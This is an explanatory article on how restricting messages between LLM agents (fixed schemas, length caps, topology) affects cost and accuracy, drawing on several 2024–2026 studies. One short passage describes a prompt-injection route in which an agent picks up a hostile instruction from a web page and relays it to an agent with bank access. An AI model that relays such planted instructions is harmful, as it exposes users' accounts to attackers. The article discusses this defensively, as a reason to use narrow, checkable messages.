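# The performance cost of restricting communication between LLM agents

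## Ways of restricting messages between AI agents, and what counts as a cost

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. An agent is such a model running in a loop, with a role, instructions and often tools such as web search or code execution. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and write to one another. For example, one agent might plan a piece of software while another writes it and a third tests it. These agents mostly write to each other in ordinary prose, which *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2025) describes as the default medium across the common frameworks.

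Developers can restrict messages between agents by requiring a fixed format, capping the length, removing the reasoning, or deciding which agents may write to which. These restrictions tend to make communication cheaper to run and easier to check. They may also make the agents worse at their task, and researchers have tried to measure how much worse.

### How a message travels

AutoGen is an open-source framework from Microsoft Research built around conversation. In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) define an agent as an entity that has a role, can send and receive messages, and keeps those messages as its context. In the framework's group chat, a manager program repeatedly selects the next speaker, collects that agent's reply, and broadcasts it to all the other agents.

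Microsoft's documentation page *Group Chat* gives a small working example in which a writer, an illustrator and an editor produce a page of a children's book. Each agent's code holds a list of every message so far, called the shared history. The illustrator's code takes only the picture description from the last message and sends it to an image model. When the writer or editor has a turn, its code sends the whole list to a language model, adds the model's reply to the list and publishes the reply to everyone. The code has to resend the list each time because the language model retains nothing between calls. In Microsoft's later Agent Framework, the orchestrator likewise gives each agent the complete conversation before its turn.

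Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. Providers bill by the token, so a message in a group chat costs money when an agent writes it and again each time another agent reads it.

Suppose four agents take turns writing 1,000-token messages, and each reads all the earlier messages before writing. Leaving aside the instructions and the task, the agents read 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens in the first round, or 6,000 together. They read 22,000 in the second round and 38,000 in the third. After three rounds they have written 12,000 tokens and read 66,000. In general, *n* messages of *m* tokens lead to *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of reading, so doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the reading. If each agent still writes 1,000 tokens per turn but shares only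 200 of them, and the rest are left out of every later call, the reading falls to 13,200 tokens and the total of reading and writing falls from 78,000 to 25,200.

*Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server which handles consecutive turns can reuse its stored computations for the earlier text and process only the new tokens. The bill may therefore grow more slowly than the token count, although the context window still fills up at the same rate.

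Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, put the mechanism in a formula. If *H*ₜ is the shared history at turn *t* and *y*ₜ is what the agent writes, a standard system sets

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ ⊕ *y*ₜ,

where ⊕ means "append". Everything in *y*ₜ becomes public, including any reasoning that the agent wrote on the way to its answer. Their own protocol, PACT, appends Π(*y*ₜ) instead, where Π cuts the output down to a short record before anyone else reads it. The agent can think at whatever length it likes, and the restriction applies only at the point of publication. Most of the designs that people call "restricted communication" are some choice of Π, though some also restrict who receives the result or how often.

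### What a developer can restrict

An agent that has investigated a failing software test and can write freely might send another agent this message: "I went through the log. The time-zone code looked suspicious, but its tests pass, so I now think parse_date() is at fault: it rejects two-digit years. Could you fix that first?" Six different rules could restrict this message.

| What the developer restricts | Example of a rule | Sample message |
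|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Valid JSON with two set fields | {"function": "parse_date", "fault": "rejects two-digit years"} |
| Vocabulary | One value from PASS, FAIL, UNSURE | FAIL |
| Length | At most ten words | parse_date() rejects two-digit years. Please fix that first. |
| Content | Conclusion only, no reasoning | The fault is in parse_date(). |
| Number of rounds | One message, no follow-up | parse_date() rejects two-digit years. I can't answer questions later, so check the log if you doubt this. |
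| Topology | Messages to the coordinator only | For the coordinator: parse_date() is at fault. Please tell whoever fixes it. |

JSON is a text format that consists of named fields and their values, and a typed schema lists which fields a message must have and what kind of value each may hold. These rules differ greatly in how much they restrict a message. JSON syntax alone rules out almost no content, since the "fault" field could hold a page of prose. With the three-word vocabulary, the message loses nearly all its detail, so the colleague learns that a test failed but has to find parse_date() alone.

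Topology is the pattern of which agents may write to which. A star topology, in which all messages go through a central agent, restricts information only if that agent withholds some of it. Microsoft's Agent Framework arranges a group chat as a star, with the orchestrator in the middle and no direct links between the other agents. The orchestrator passes every reply on to everybody, so all the agents read the same text as they would if they wrote to each other directly.

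When links carry separate messages, the number of links strongly affects traffic. Four agents that all write to each other send 12 messages a round, while three workers that each exchange one message with a hub produce 6 in total. Yuan and colleagues work out the worst case for debate, a method in which every agent criticises every other agent's answer over several rounds. With *N* agents, the number of messages per round grows as *N*². If each message also lengthens with the exchanges it carries, total traffic over *T* rounds grows as *N*²*T*². They treat the number of links and message length as two ways to control total traffic, so a developer can remove links when bandwidth is scarce and shorten messages when tokens are expensive.

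Experiments seldom change only one row of the table. PACT, for example, fixes the syntax of messages by requiring three fields (ACTION, STATE and RESULT), restricts their content by dropping the reasoning, and also makes them shorter. If a team does better under PACT, any of these changes might be responsible.

The same difficulty appears in a preliminary comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested five ways of passing on an agent's output: the full text, a concise version, the conclusion only, a brief summary, and only the "artifact", meaning the plan or critique that the agent's role exists to produce. They produced the concise version by switching off the model's reasoning mode, so the sender thought less as well as writing less. The artifact-only rule restricted content, but it also affected the length and number of rounds. Two agents who had to pool their evidence talked for longer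 under this rule and used about three times as many tokens, whereas a developer would expect a shorter conversation and fewer tokens. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the cues that agents use to end a conversation.

### What the common protocols fix

Two open standards now cover much of this traffic, and both restrict it only loosely. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools. All its messages must follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard layout for requests and responses (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every tool must have an input schema (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), so a weather tool can require a text field for "location". An output schema is optional, and a tool without one may return prose such as "Partly cloudy". If a tool has an output schema, the server must return data that fits it, such as numbers for temperature and humidity. Even then, the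 example schema includes a "conditions" field that accepts any string, which could be a paragraph or an instruction.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, connects agents to other agents. Its version 1.0 dates from March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took in the project that August, lists four objects that A2A standardises: a card that describes an agent, a task, a message, and an artifact that the task produced. A task moves through a fixed list of states, such as submitted, working and completed. The parts of a message may be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, and the agents decide which. An earlier version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives as one aim that agents can work together without access to each other's internal state. An agent may therefore keep its reasoning private, but it doesn't have to. MCP and A2A thus standardise the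 format of messages but leave most of the content open. The developer still decides what to send and when, as Yuan and colleagues note of A2A.

Stricter designs are older than language models. Zhou and colleagues describe KQML and ACL, two agent languages from earlier multi-agent research that gave each type of message a defined meaning, with preconditions and expected effects. Developers of language-model agents have mostly let them communicate in prose instead, since the models can handle it.

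### Why restrict messages at all

Cost is the most obvious reason to restrict messages, and most of it comes from agents rereading the shared history. It has become more pressing as the use of models has grown. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. These figures cover all use of the service and don't show how much came from agents rereading one another's messages.

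Developers also restrict messages to make systems more reliable, especially when an ordinary program has to act on what a model wrote. In the children's book example in AutoGen's documentation, the writer has to begin its description of the picture with the word ILLUSTRATION, and the illustrator's code searches for that word and takes the text after it. In the sample run, the writer put the word in bold type with a colon, so the extracted description starts with stray punctuation. The image model still worked, but the code that ends the chat is more fragile. It checks whether the editor's message contains "APPROVE", so an editor who wrote "I cannot APPROVE this yet" would also end the chat. A field that could hold only "approve" or "reject" would prevent this.

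Zhou and colleagues argue more broadly that prose makes agents less reliable because it is ambiguous and redundant, and small misunderstandings build up over many turns until the agents no longer share an understanding of the task. They do not test this claim, and much of their argument applies to any discrete message, including a JSON field.

The remaining motive is control over what the agents can do together. An agent that reads unknown web pages may pick up a hostile instruction there and, if it can send prose, pass it on to another agent that has access to a bank account. Limiting its messages to a date or a yes or no prevents this. Narrow messages are also easier to check. Wu and colleagues built a chess game in which a separate board agent tested every proposed move against the rules and asked for another if the move was illegal. When they removed the board agent and only told the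 players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games. A program can check a chess move completely because the set of legal moves is finite and known, but no program can check a paragraph of advice that thoroughly. However, Zhou and colleagues accept that prose helps human supervisors follow what agents are doing.

### The competitiveness penalty

The competitiveness penalty is how much worse a restricted system does than the best unrestricted alternative in results, cost or speed. It matters because of the worry that developers who restrict messages will fall behind those who do not.

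The first number is the penalty, which is the difference in score at an equal token budget. Let *U*(*B*) be the percentage of tasks that the best unrestricted system solves when its agents may read and write *B* tokens in total, and *R*(*B*) the percentage that the restricted system solves with the same *B*. The penalty is *U*(*B*) − *R*(*B*), in percentage points, and a negative value means that the restriction helped. The second number is tokens per solved task, which is all the tokens used, including those used on failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Either number can be misleading on its own. For example, a system that solves only the few easiest tasks may use very few tokens per solved task and still be useless.

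Huang and colleagues report both a score and a cost. They added PACT to SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software, and ran it on 500 real problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. SWE-agent runs a single agent here, so messages pass from one turn to the next rather than between agents, but the history accumulates in the same way.

| SWE-agent | Without PACT | With PACT |
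|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 128 (25.6%) | 121 (24.2%) |
| Input tokens | 314.6 million | 156.0 million |
| Tokens per solved task | 2.46 million | 1.30 million |

The restricted version scored 1.4 points lower, a gap of seven tasks that could well be due to chance, but it read half as many tokens. If the unrestricted version had worked through the list at its average rate and stopped at 156 million tokens, it would have solved about 63 tasks. That comparison overstates the case for PACT, since a sensible developer would tighten the limit on each task before abandoning half the list. The experiment did not measure *U*(*B*) at the smaller budget, or what the restricted version could have done with the tokens it saved, such as retrying the tasks it failed. With OpenHands, another coding program, the restricted version solved more tasks (115 against 97) and used about 10% fewer tokens per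 solved task.

Giving every method the same limit per call does not make their total budgets equal. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues applied the same per-call cap to every method on four question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Using Qwen3-14B, a four-agent team with PACT averaged 71.2% on about 20,000 tokens per problem. A debate among four agents averaged 71.1% but used about 102,000 tokens, roughly five times as many. The measured effect of the restriction also depends on the baseline. PACT scored five points higher than a team with the same roles that wrote free prose (66.2%), but only 0.1 points higher than debate. Under the definition, the comparison should be with the best unrestricted system, not the most similar one.

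Prompts, the written instructions that each agent receives, can distort the comparison just as badly. Wu and colleagues tried two prompts for choosing the next speaker in a group chat, on 12 tasks they had written themselves. The prompt that framed the choice as role-play often led to a higher success rate and fewer model calls than the one based purely on the task, although the permitted form of the messages was the same. A researcher who spends weeks on the instructions for a new schema but takes the free-prose prompts from an old paper will therefore credit the schema with some of the benefit of that work. The bias favors prose when someone adds a schema to a system whose earlier developers had refined its prompts for prose.

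The prompts cannot be identical, because they have to tell each agent the rules of its channel. A researcher can equalise the effort by revising each version's prompt the same number of times, using practice tasks kept separate from the test. The researcher can also count the tokens for instructions, schemas and rejected messages in *B*.

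## What a narrow channel must lose in theory

Restricting messages can hurt performance in ways that better prompts cannot fix. If a message leaves out a fact that the receiver needs and can't find elsewhere, even a perfect receiver will sometimes get the answer wrong. Information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one quantity from another, places limits of this kind on any model.

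### The data-processing inequality

Let *Y* be the correct answer to a task, *C* everything the sender has seen, and *M* the message that the sender writes on the basis of *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much seeing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If the sender knows nothing about *Y* beyond what is in *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*).

By the data-processing inequality, a message *M* cannot carry more information about the answer than the sender's evidence *C* does. Tran and Kiela (2026) prove in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the best method using *C* has an error rate no higher than that of the best method using only *M*. This is because anyone who holds *C* could write the same message, apply the receiver's method to it and be right equally often.

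By the same reasoning, when a developer shortens a message, the short version cannot contain more information about the answer than the full one. PACT's short records did better than free prose, but this doesn't contradict the inequality, which limits what a perfect reader could extract. Language models extract less than a perfect reader would, and a shorter text may be easier for them to use.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this distinction precise by counting only the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract. An encrypted letter holds as much information as the original for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for anyone else until somebody decrypts it. Processing can therefore add information on this measure, though *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that it creates nothing new and only makes the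 existing information easier to use. An agent that reduces ten pages of log to "parse_date() rejects two-digit years" may help another agent in the same way.

Tran and Kiela used the inequality to predict that one agent would match or beat a team when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. They tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, with four models and five team designs. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, while a team whose members worked through the steps in turn averaged 37.9%. At 5,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.7% and the best team design, debate, averaged 42.0%. With one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the single agent on the harder set of questions (47.0% against 41.9%). These teams passed ordinary text, so the differences reflect the effect of dividing the work rather than of using a narrow format.

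The prediction assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context. To see what happens when it can't, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30%, but the team was clearly ahead at 70%. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

*PACE* (2026) adds that teams can get around the limit when a task needs parallel tools, isolated execution or separate contexts. Separate contexts matter most when messages are restricted, because each agent holds evidence that the others can't see, and the agents have to share some of it.

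### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separate three requirements for this situation. Sufficiency means that the message format can hold the information the decision requires. Selection means that the sender picks out the relevant evidence, and utilization means that the receiver draws the right conclusion from the message. A message that can only be PASS or FAIL is insufficient for an agent that has to find the faulty function. If the format has a field for the function but the sender fills in the wrong one, selection has failed. A better model can correct failures of selection and utilization, but not an insufficient format, which has to be changed.

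Chu and Shen measure insufficiency for a format in which each agent reports only a probability, an extreme case of sending the conclusion without the reasoning. Let *Y* be an outcome that is either 0 or 1, *S* the information that all agents share, and *U* all their private evidence together. Let *P*∗ be the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from *S* and its own part of *U*.

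Forecasts are scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). The loss is zero if the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 100%, and it becomes very large as that probability approaches zero.

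The lowest average log loss that anyone can reach with some information *Z* is *H*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains after seeing *S* and *Z*. The reporting loss is how much this minimum rises when a reader gets the probabilities instead of the evidence:

Δ = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*∗) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*).

Anyone who has *S* and *U* can calculate *P*∗, so adding *P*∗ to them changes nothing, and *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*) equals *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*, *P*∗). Substituting gives

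Δ = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*∗) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*, *P*∗) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*∗).

In words, the reporting loss is what the evidence would still tell a reader who already had every agent's probability.

### When probabilities lose everything and when they lose nothing

Suppose one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are each equally likely to be type A or type B, independently of each other. The question is whether the delivery matches the order.

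| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Both agents correctly report a 50% chance of a match in every row, because neither connector type alone makes a match more likely. Someone who reads only the two reports is left with the full uncertainty of log 2, while someone who sees both connector types has none. The reporting loss is therefore log 2 − 0 = 0.693 nats, or one bit.

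Exchanging the connector types removes the loss without requiring a longer message, since "A" is shorter than "50%". A schema with a field for the connector type would be just as narrow as one with a field for a probability, but the developer has to know in advance that the connector type matters.

Agents lose nothing by sending only probabilities when their private evidence is independent given the outcome. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, a machine is faulty with probability 1/2. All three agents see the result of a shared inspection, which is right 75% of the time in one version, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The sensor readings are independent of one another given whether the machine is faulty.

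Suppose the inspection and two sensors indicate a fault but the third sensor does not. The odds of a fault are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The inspection gives odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Each sensor that indicates a fault multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and one that doesn't multiplies them by 3/7. The correct joint odds are therefore 3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7, a probability of 87.5%.

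Now suppose the agents send only their own probabilities. The first two have odds of 7 and the third has odds of 9/7, so they report 87.5%, 87.5% and 56.25%. Multiplying the three odds gives 63, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the shared odds of 3 gives 7, the correct answer. In general, with *n* agents, the reader multiplies their odds and divides by the shared odds *n* − 1 times. A reader who forgot to divide would get 98.4%, and one who averaged the reports would get 77.1%.

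How the reader combines the reports therefore matters as much as the format. Across the 32 possible patterns of readings, the corrected rule recovered the exact probability with both of the Qwen models in the study, for an average loss of 0.440 nats. Averaging gave a loss of 0.514 nats, and multiplying without the correction gave 0.560. The bare probabilities also took more tokens to deliver here, 33.6 compared with 24 for the sensor readings themselves.

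### Testing the reporting loss

Chu and Shen ran a more detailed version of the connector task with three models (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B). One agent knew an order's requirements for connector, capacity and temperature, and the other knew the product's specifications. Of the 64 combinations, they used four for development and 60 for testing. When the agents reported probabilities and a program combined them by the corrected rule, the result was right in 44 of the 60 test cases with each model. When a program instead forwarded the relevant specifications to a model, each model was right in all 60.

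Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so their 16 errors came from the format. The score of 44 out of 60 also overstates how well the format works. If a product passes whenever its capacity and temperature ratings are at least as high as the order requires, only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible, so a program that always answered "incompatible" would get between 42 and 46 of the 60 right.

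In another experiment, Chu and Shen varied the size of the reporting loss. Two agents each had a sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the bits matched was a further clue, but one bit alone revealed nothing. Chu and Shen changed how reliable the sensors and the clue were to create nine settings with predicted losses from 0 to 0.693 nats. For Qwen 27B, the measured gap between combined probabilities and full evidence was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in every setting, such as 0.290 against a predicted 0.275. Three of the settings were equally difficult for a reader with all the evidence, and the gap still followed the prediction, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

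The reporting loss is a mathematical identity, so it doesn't need experimental support. The close match shows that Qwen 27B estimated probabilities and read evidence accurately enough for its results to follow the identity. Qwen 9B was less reliable and gave 19 invalid answers out of 288 when it read the full evidence, each of which received a fixed penalty of 13.8 nats. With these penalties included, the probability format did better than the full evidence in six of the nine settings, even though it carried less information. A narrow format can therefore beat a wider one when the model that reads the messages is weak.

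### The value of a question

In the cases so far, the agents knew which decision they had to make. But often a sender doesn't know which part of its evidence the receiver will need, and then whether the receiver can ask for it matters a great deal.

Computer scientists study this as the INDEX problem. Alice has a list of *K* bits, Bob has a number *i* between 1 and *K*, and Bob has to output the *i*th bit. If only Alice may speak, she needs *K* bits to guarantee that Bob can answer. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) use a counting argument for a related problem that also applies here. There are 2ᴷ possible lists. With fewer than *K* bits, Alice has fewer than 2ᴷ messages of a fixed length, so she must send the same message for two different lists. These lists differ in at least one position, and if Bob needs that position, his answer will be wrong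 for one of them.

The message must still grow in proportion to *K* even if Alice and Bob share random numbers and may err with a fixed probability below one half. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) credits this result to Ablayev (1996) and to Kremer, Nisan and Ron (1999).

If Bob may speak first, he sends *i*, which takes log₂ *K* bits (rounded up), and Alice replies with one bit. For *K* = 64, that is 6 + 1 = 7 bits, compared with 64 if Alice has to send everything. For *K* = 1,024, it is 11 bits instead of 1,024. Agents allowed only one message can therefore need to send far more bits than agents who are limited to a few bits per message but can ask a question.

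Chu and Shen turned INDEX into a repair-manual task. One agent had a table of 16 or 64 error codes, each marked as needing service or not, and the other had the code a machine was showing. They made 50 tables of each size and limited the messages to 64 tokens in total. Each entry was a labelled fact such as "E017=1", so the full table took 124 tokens for 16 codes and 460 for 64.

When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a program sent as many entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. Only seven entries fit, and they included the right one in 29 cases, so most of the other correct answers must have been guesses. When the agent with the table already knew the code, the models answered all 100 cases correctly with either method. For Qwen 27B, asking first reduced the loss by 0.484 nats more when the code was private than when both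 agents knew it (95% confidence interval 0.421 to 0.548).

The advantage of asking disappeared when Chu and Shen wrote the table more compactly, in hexadecimal digits. Each digit stands for four entries, so 64 entries fit into 16 characters. The whole table and the code then took at most 33 tokens, while the question-and-reply method always had a limit of 64. Chu and Shen tested the compact version with Qwen 27B on 25 tables of each size and added larger tables.

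| Entries in table | Token limit for hex table | Whole table delivered? | Correct from hex table | Correct after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | Yes | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 256 | 64 | No | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 256 | 256 | Yes | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 1,024 | 64 | No | 18 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 1,024 | 256 | Yes | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the reader received the complete table and still made three mistakes. To look up entry 700, for instance, it has to find the 175th digit, convert it to four bits and take the last one. Chu and Shen repeated these 25 cases with identical prompts but raised the reader's reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, and it got them all right. The reader had therefore made the earlier mistakes because it failed to use the information it had, which was sufficient.

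Asking first also took more computation. With 1,024 entries, it required delivering only 28 tokens per case, while sending the complete hex table required about 244. But asking first took three model calls instead of one, and the models processed about 42,600 tokens per case, compared with 5,100 for the table. A developer who pays for every token would pay about eight times as much to ask first.

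### Failures by the agents themselves

The protocol with a question helps only if the agent asks one, and Gemma often didn't. The code failed to reach the reader in 32 of 50 cases, nearly always because the agent sent an empty message. Gemma got 35 of 50 right under the protocol with a question and 37 under the one without. It was right in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader.

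Selection also failed when the Qwen models chose table entries themselves. Every code was equally likely, so they should have sent as many entries as possible. The instructions advised at most five, and Qwen 9B sent 2.8 on average. It answered 66 of 100 cases correctly, compared with 74 when a program filled the available space.

In the product task, letting agents speak in turn lowered the scores of Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B to 50 and 53 out of 60. Chu and Shen traced every error to a missing fact. The first speaker could have sent its three relevant facts in 19 of its 21 tokens, but a cautious planning guide limited it to two facts. When the agents chose their facts separately, with 32 tokens each and a guide that allowed four facts, both models scored 60. The total limit was 64 tokens in both versions, so the errors came from how the protocol divided the limit rather than from its size.

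The tasks in these experiments are synthetic, with known probabilities and yes-or-no answers, and real work seldom comes with a list of labelled facts. The models are small and quantized, meaning their weights are stored at reduced precision to save memory. The main results use one run per case, and those for the largest tables use only 25 cases each. The agents never conversed freely, since at the 64-token limit they could send only facts from a list, and at higher limits they could add a comment. The study therefore compares narrow formats with one another and does not estimate the competitiveness penalty against unrestricted prose.

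### Message length as a noisy channel

Chu and Shen ask whether a message contains the right facts. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) instead treats short messages as unreliable. In its model, each agent casts a yes-or-no vote and sends it in a message of *m* tokens, which the receiver misreads with probability ε(*m*). The paper assumes that longer messages are misread less often.

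An agent's bias μ, the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, describes its quality. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a bias of 0.8. Sending its vote multiplies the bias by γ(*m*) = 1 − 2ε(*m*). If receivers misread 5% of messages (ε = 0.05), γ is 0.9. After the vote passes through five agents that add no evidence of their own, the bias is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47, so the final answer is right only about 74% of the time.

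Voting can make up for such losses. Suppose agents report in groups of five to a coordinator that takes the majority vote, and the coordinators report in groups of five to the next level. If the agents are slightly better than chance and make independent errors, a majority of five multiplies their bias by 1.875, so each level multiplies it by 1.875 × γ(*m*). With each added level, accuracy rises towards a ceiling if this product is above 1 and falls towards chance otherwise. The break-even point is γ ≈ 0.53, where receivers misread about 23% of messages.

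Agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps less. If all five agents vote identically half the time, the multiplier falls from 1.875 to about 1.44, and the hierarchy can tolerate only about 15% of messages being misread. By this calculation, a system of similar agents needs clearer messages than a diverse one.

Longer messages leave room for fewer senders. A coordinator that can read 100,000 tokens can take 100 messages of 1,000 tokens or 1,000 messages of 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the total budget grows, the best message length stays the same or increases. If this held for real systems, a fixed cap on message length might reduce performance only slightly at first, but more as developers gave each task a larger token budget.

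The proof holds group size fixed and applies only while accuracy is well below its ceiling. It also assumes that extra length always makes a message clearer, which is doubtful for language models, given that PACT's short records did better than full prose. The result doesn't show that prose is better than structured messages, since Liu and colleagues accept that a better schema could make messages clearer at the same length.

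They tested the model on simulated votes in groups of five with γ = 0.6, not on real agents. When they varied how often the agents shared errors, they found the predicted change from improvement to collapse, which confirms the mathematics under its own assumptions. They also argue that the results of a large evaluation by Kim and colleagues (2025) fit the theory, for instance because adding agents helped less when a single agent was already strong. That match is qualitative and could have other explanations.

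Liu and colleagues propose measuring γ(*m*) by asking one model to put a random yes or no into at most *m* tokens and checking how often another model reads it correctly. A capable model could probably do this almost perfectly with one token, so the test would give a γ near 1 at every length. In Chu and Shen's experiments, by contrast, short messages did harm mainly because they left out the fact the receiver needed.

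## Experiments on a single model that must write in a fixed format

The theory above takes the sender's evidence as given and describes how much of it fits into a message. But an agent on a typed channel also has to write its message in a fixed schema, and it may reason worse while it does so. Suppose the agent with the failing test would have traced the fault to parse_date() if it could write freely, but blames the time-zone code when it has to fill in JSON fields. Its message then contains the wrong diagnosis, and a better receiver can't do much to correct it.

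The format penalty is a model's accuracy when it answers freely minus its accuracy when it must use a set format. A researcher can measure it with just one model by asking the same questions twice and changing only the form of the answer.

### Four ways to impose a format

The simplest way to get a model to use a fixed format is a format request, a sentence in the prompt such as "Reply in JSON with the fields 'reasoning' and 'answer'". The model can still ignore it. Some providers also offer JSON mode, a setting that makes the model produce valid JSON but doesn't specify the fields.

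Constrained decoding enforces the whole schema. A model writes one token at a time, and for each position it gives every possible token a probability. A program removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the rest:

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens) if *x* is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the next field may hold only PASS, FAIL or UNSURE, and the model gives 60% to "Probably", 25% to "FAIL" and 15% to "PASS". The program enforcing the format removes "Probably" and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.40, so FAIL gets 62.5% and PASS gets 37.5%. A model that would have discussed the evidence in a sentence must now choose a label immediately. The developer gets a message that a program can read. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists as a benefit that developers no longer need to validate or retry badly formatted responses.

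With forced function calling, the model must answer by calling a tool, so its output is the tool's arguments. If the tool has no argument for reasoning, the model may have nowhere to reason.

### The 2024 claim and its critics

The claim that formats harm reasoning goes back to Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?* They tested five small or cheap models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine differently worded prompts for each format. The schema had only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer. JSON results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied greatly between models.

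| Model | Plain text | JSON, any fields | JSON, set fields | Unreadable with set fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that unreadable output was not the main cause of the losses. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points although a program could read nearly all its answers. But 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's answers were unreadable, so most of its 63-point loss probably came from broken JSON rather than bad arithmetic, and the same may be true of Llama.

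One of the worst results was GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 1.8% in JSON mode on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The low score came from the order of the fields. Tam and colleagues found that every response put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model generated its answer before any reasoning. On classification, formats often helped. Choosing among 49 diseases, Gemini scored 41.6% in plain text, 60.3% with a JSON request and 84.9% in JSON mode.

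In November 2024, .txt, a company that works on structured generation, published a rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts for the two conditions were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON, a schema or which tool. He also objected that Tam and colleagues had a second model extract the answers from the text, a method that tolerates a good deal of untidiness. On one recorded set of free-text answers from Llama 3 8B, a strict search pattern marked 35% correct, the second model 57%, and a broader set of patterns that Kurt wrote by hand 61%. If the receiver in an agent system is a program that uses a strict pattern, 35% is the relevant figure for free text.

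Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained decoding scored slightly higher on all three, for example 78% against 77% on GSM8K. However, Castillo noticed in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) that Kurt's "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON in two of the tasks. Those two comparisons tested whether enforcing JSON does harm, but they could not detect any harm from asking for it.

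Castillo removed the JSON from the free-text prompts and got much the same result for Llama. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in free text and JSON on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects, which requires tracking a series of swaps, it scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% under constrained decoding. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. The rebuttal therefore explains much of the original result, but at least one model did worse in JSON even when the prompts were carefully written to be fair.

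### Loss from the prompt and loss from the decoder

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked where the remaining loss comes from. They tested ten models writing in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The other four were available only through their providers. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The required structures were simple, such as a reasoning section followed by an answer for the mathematics problems.

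| Model | Free text | Change with format request | Change with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
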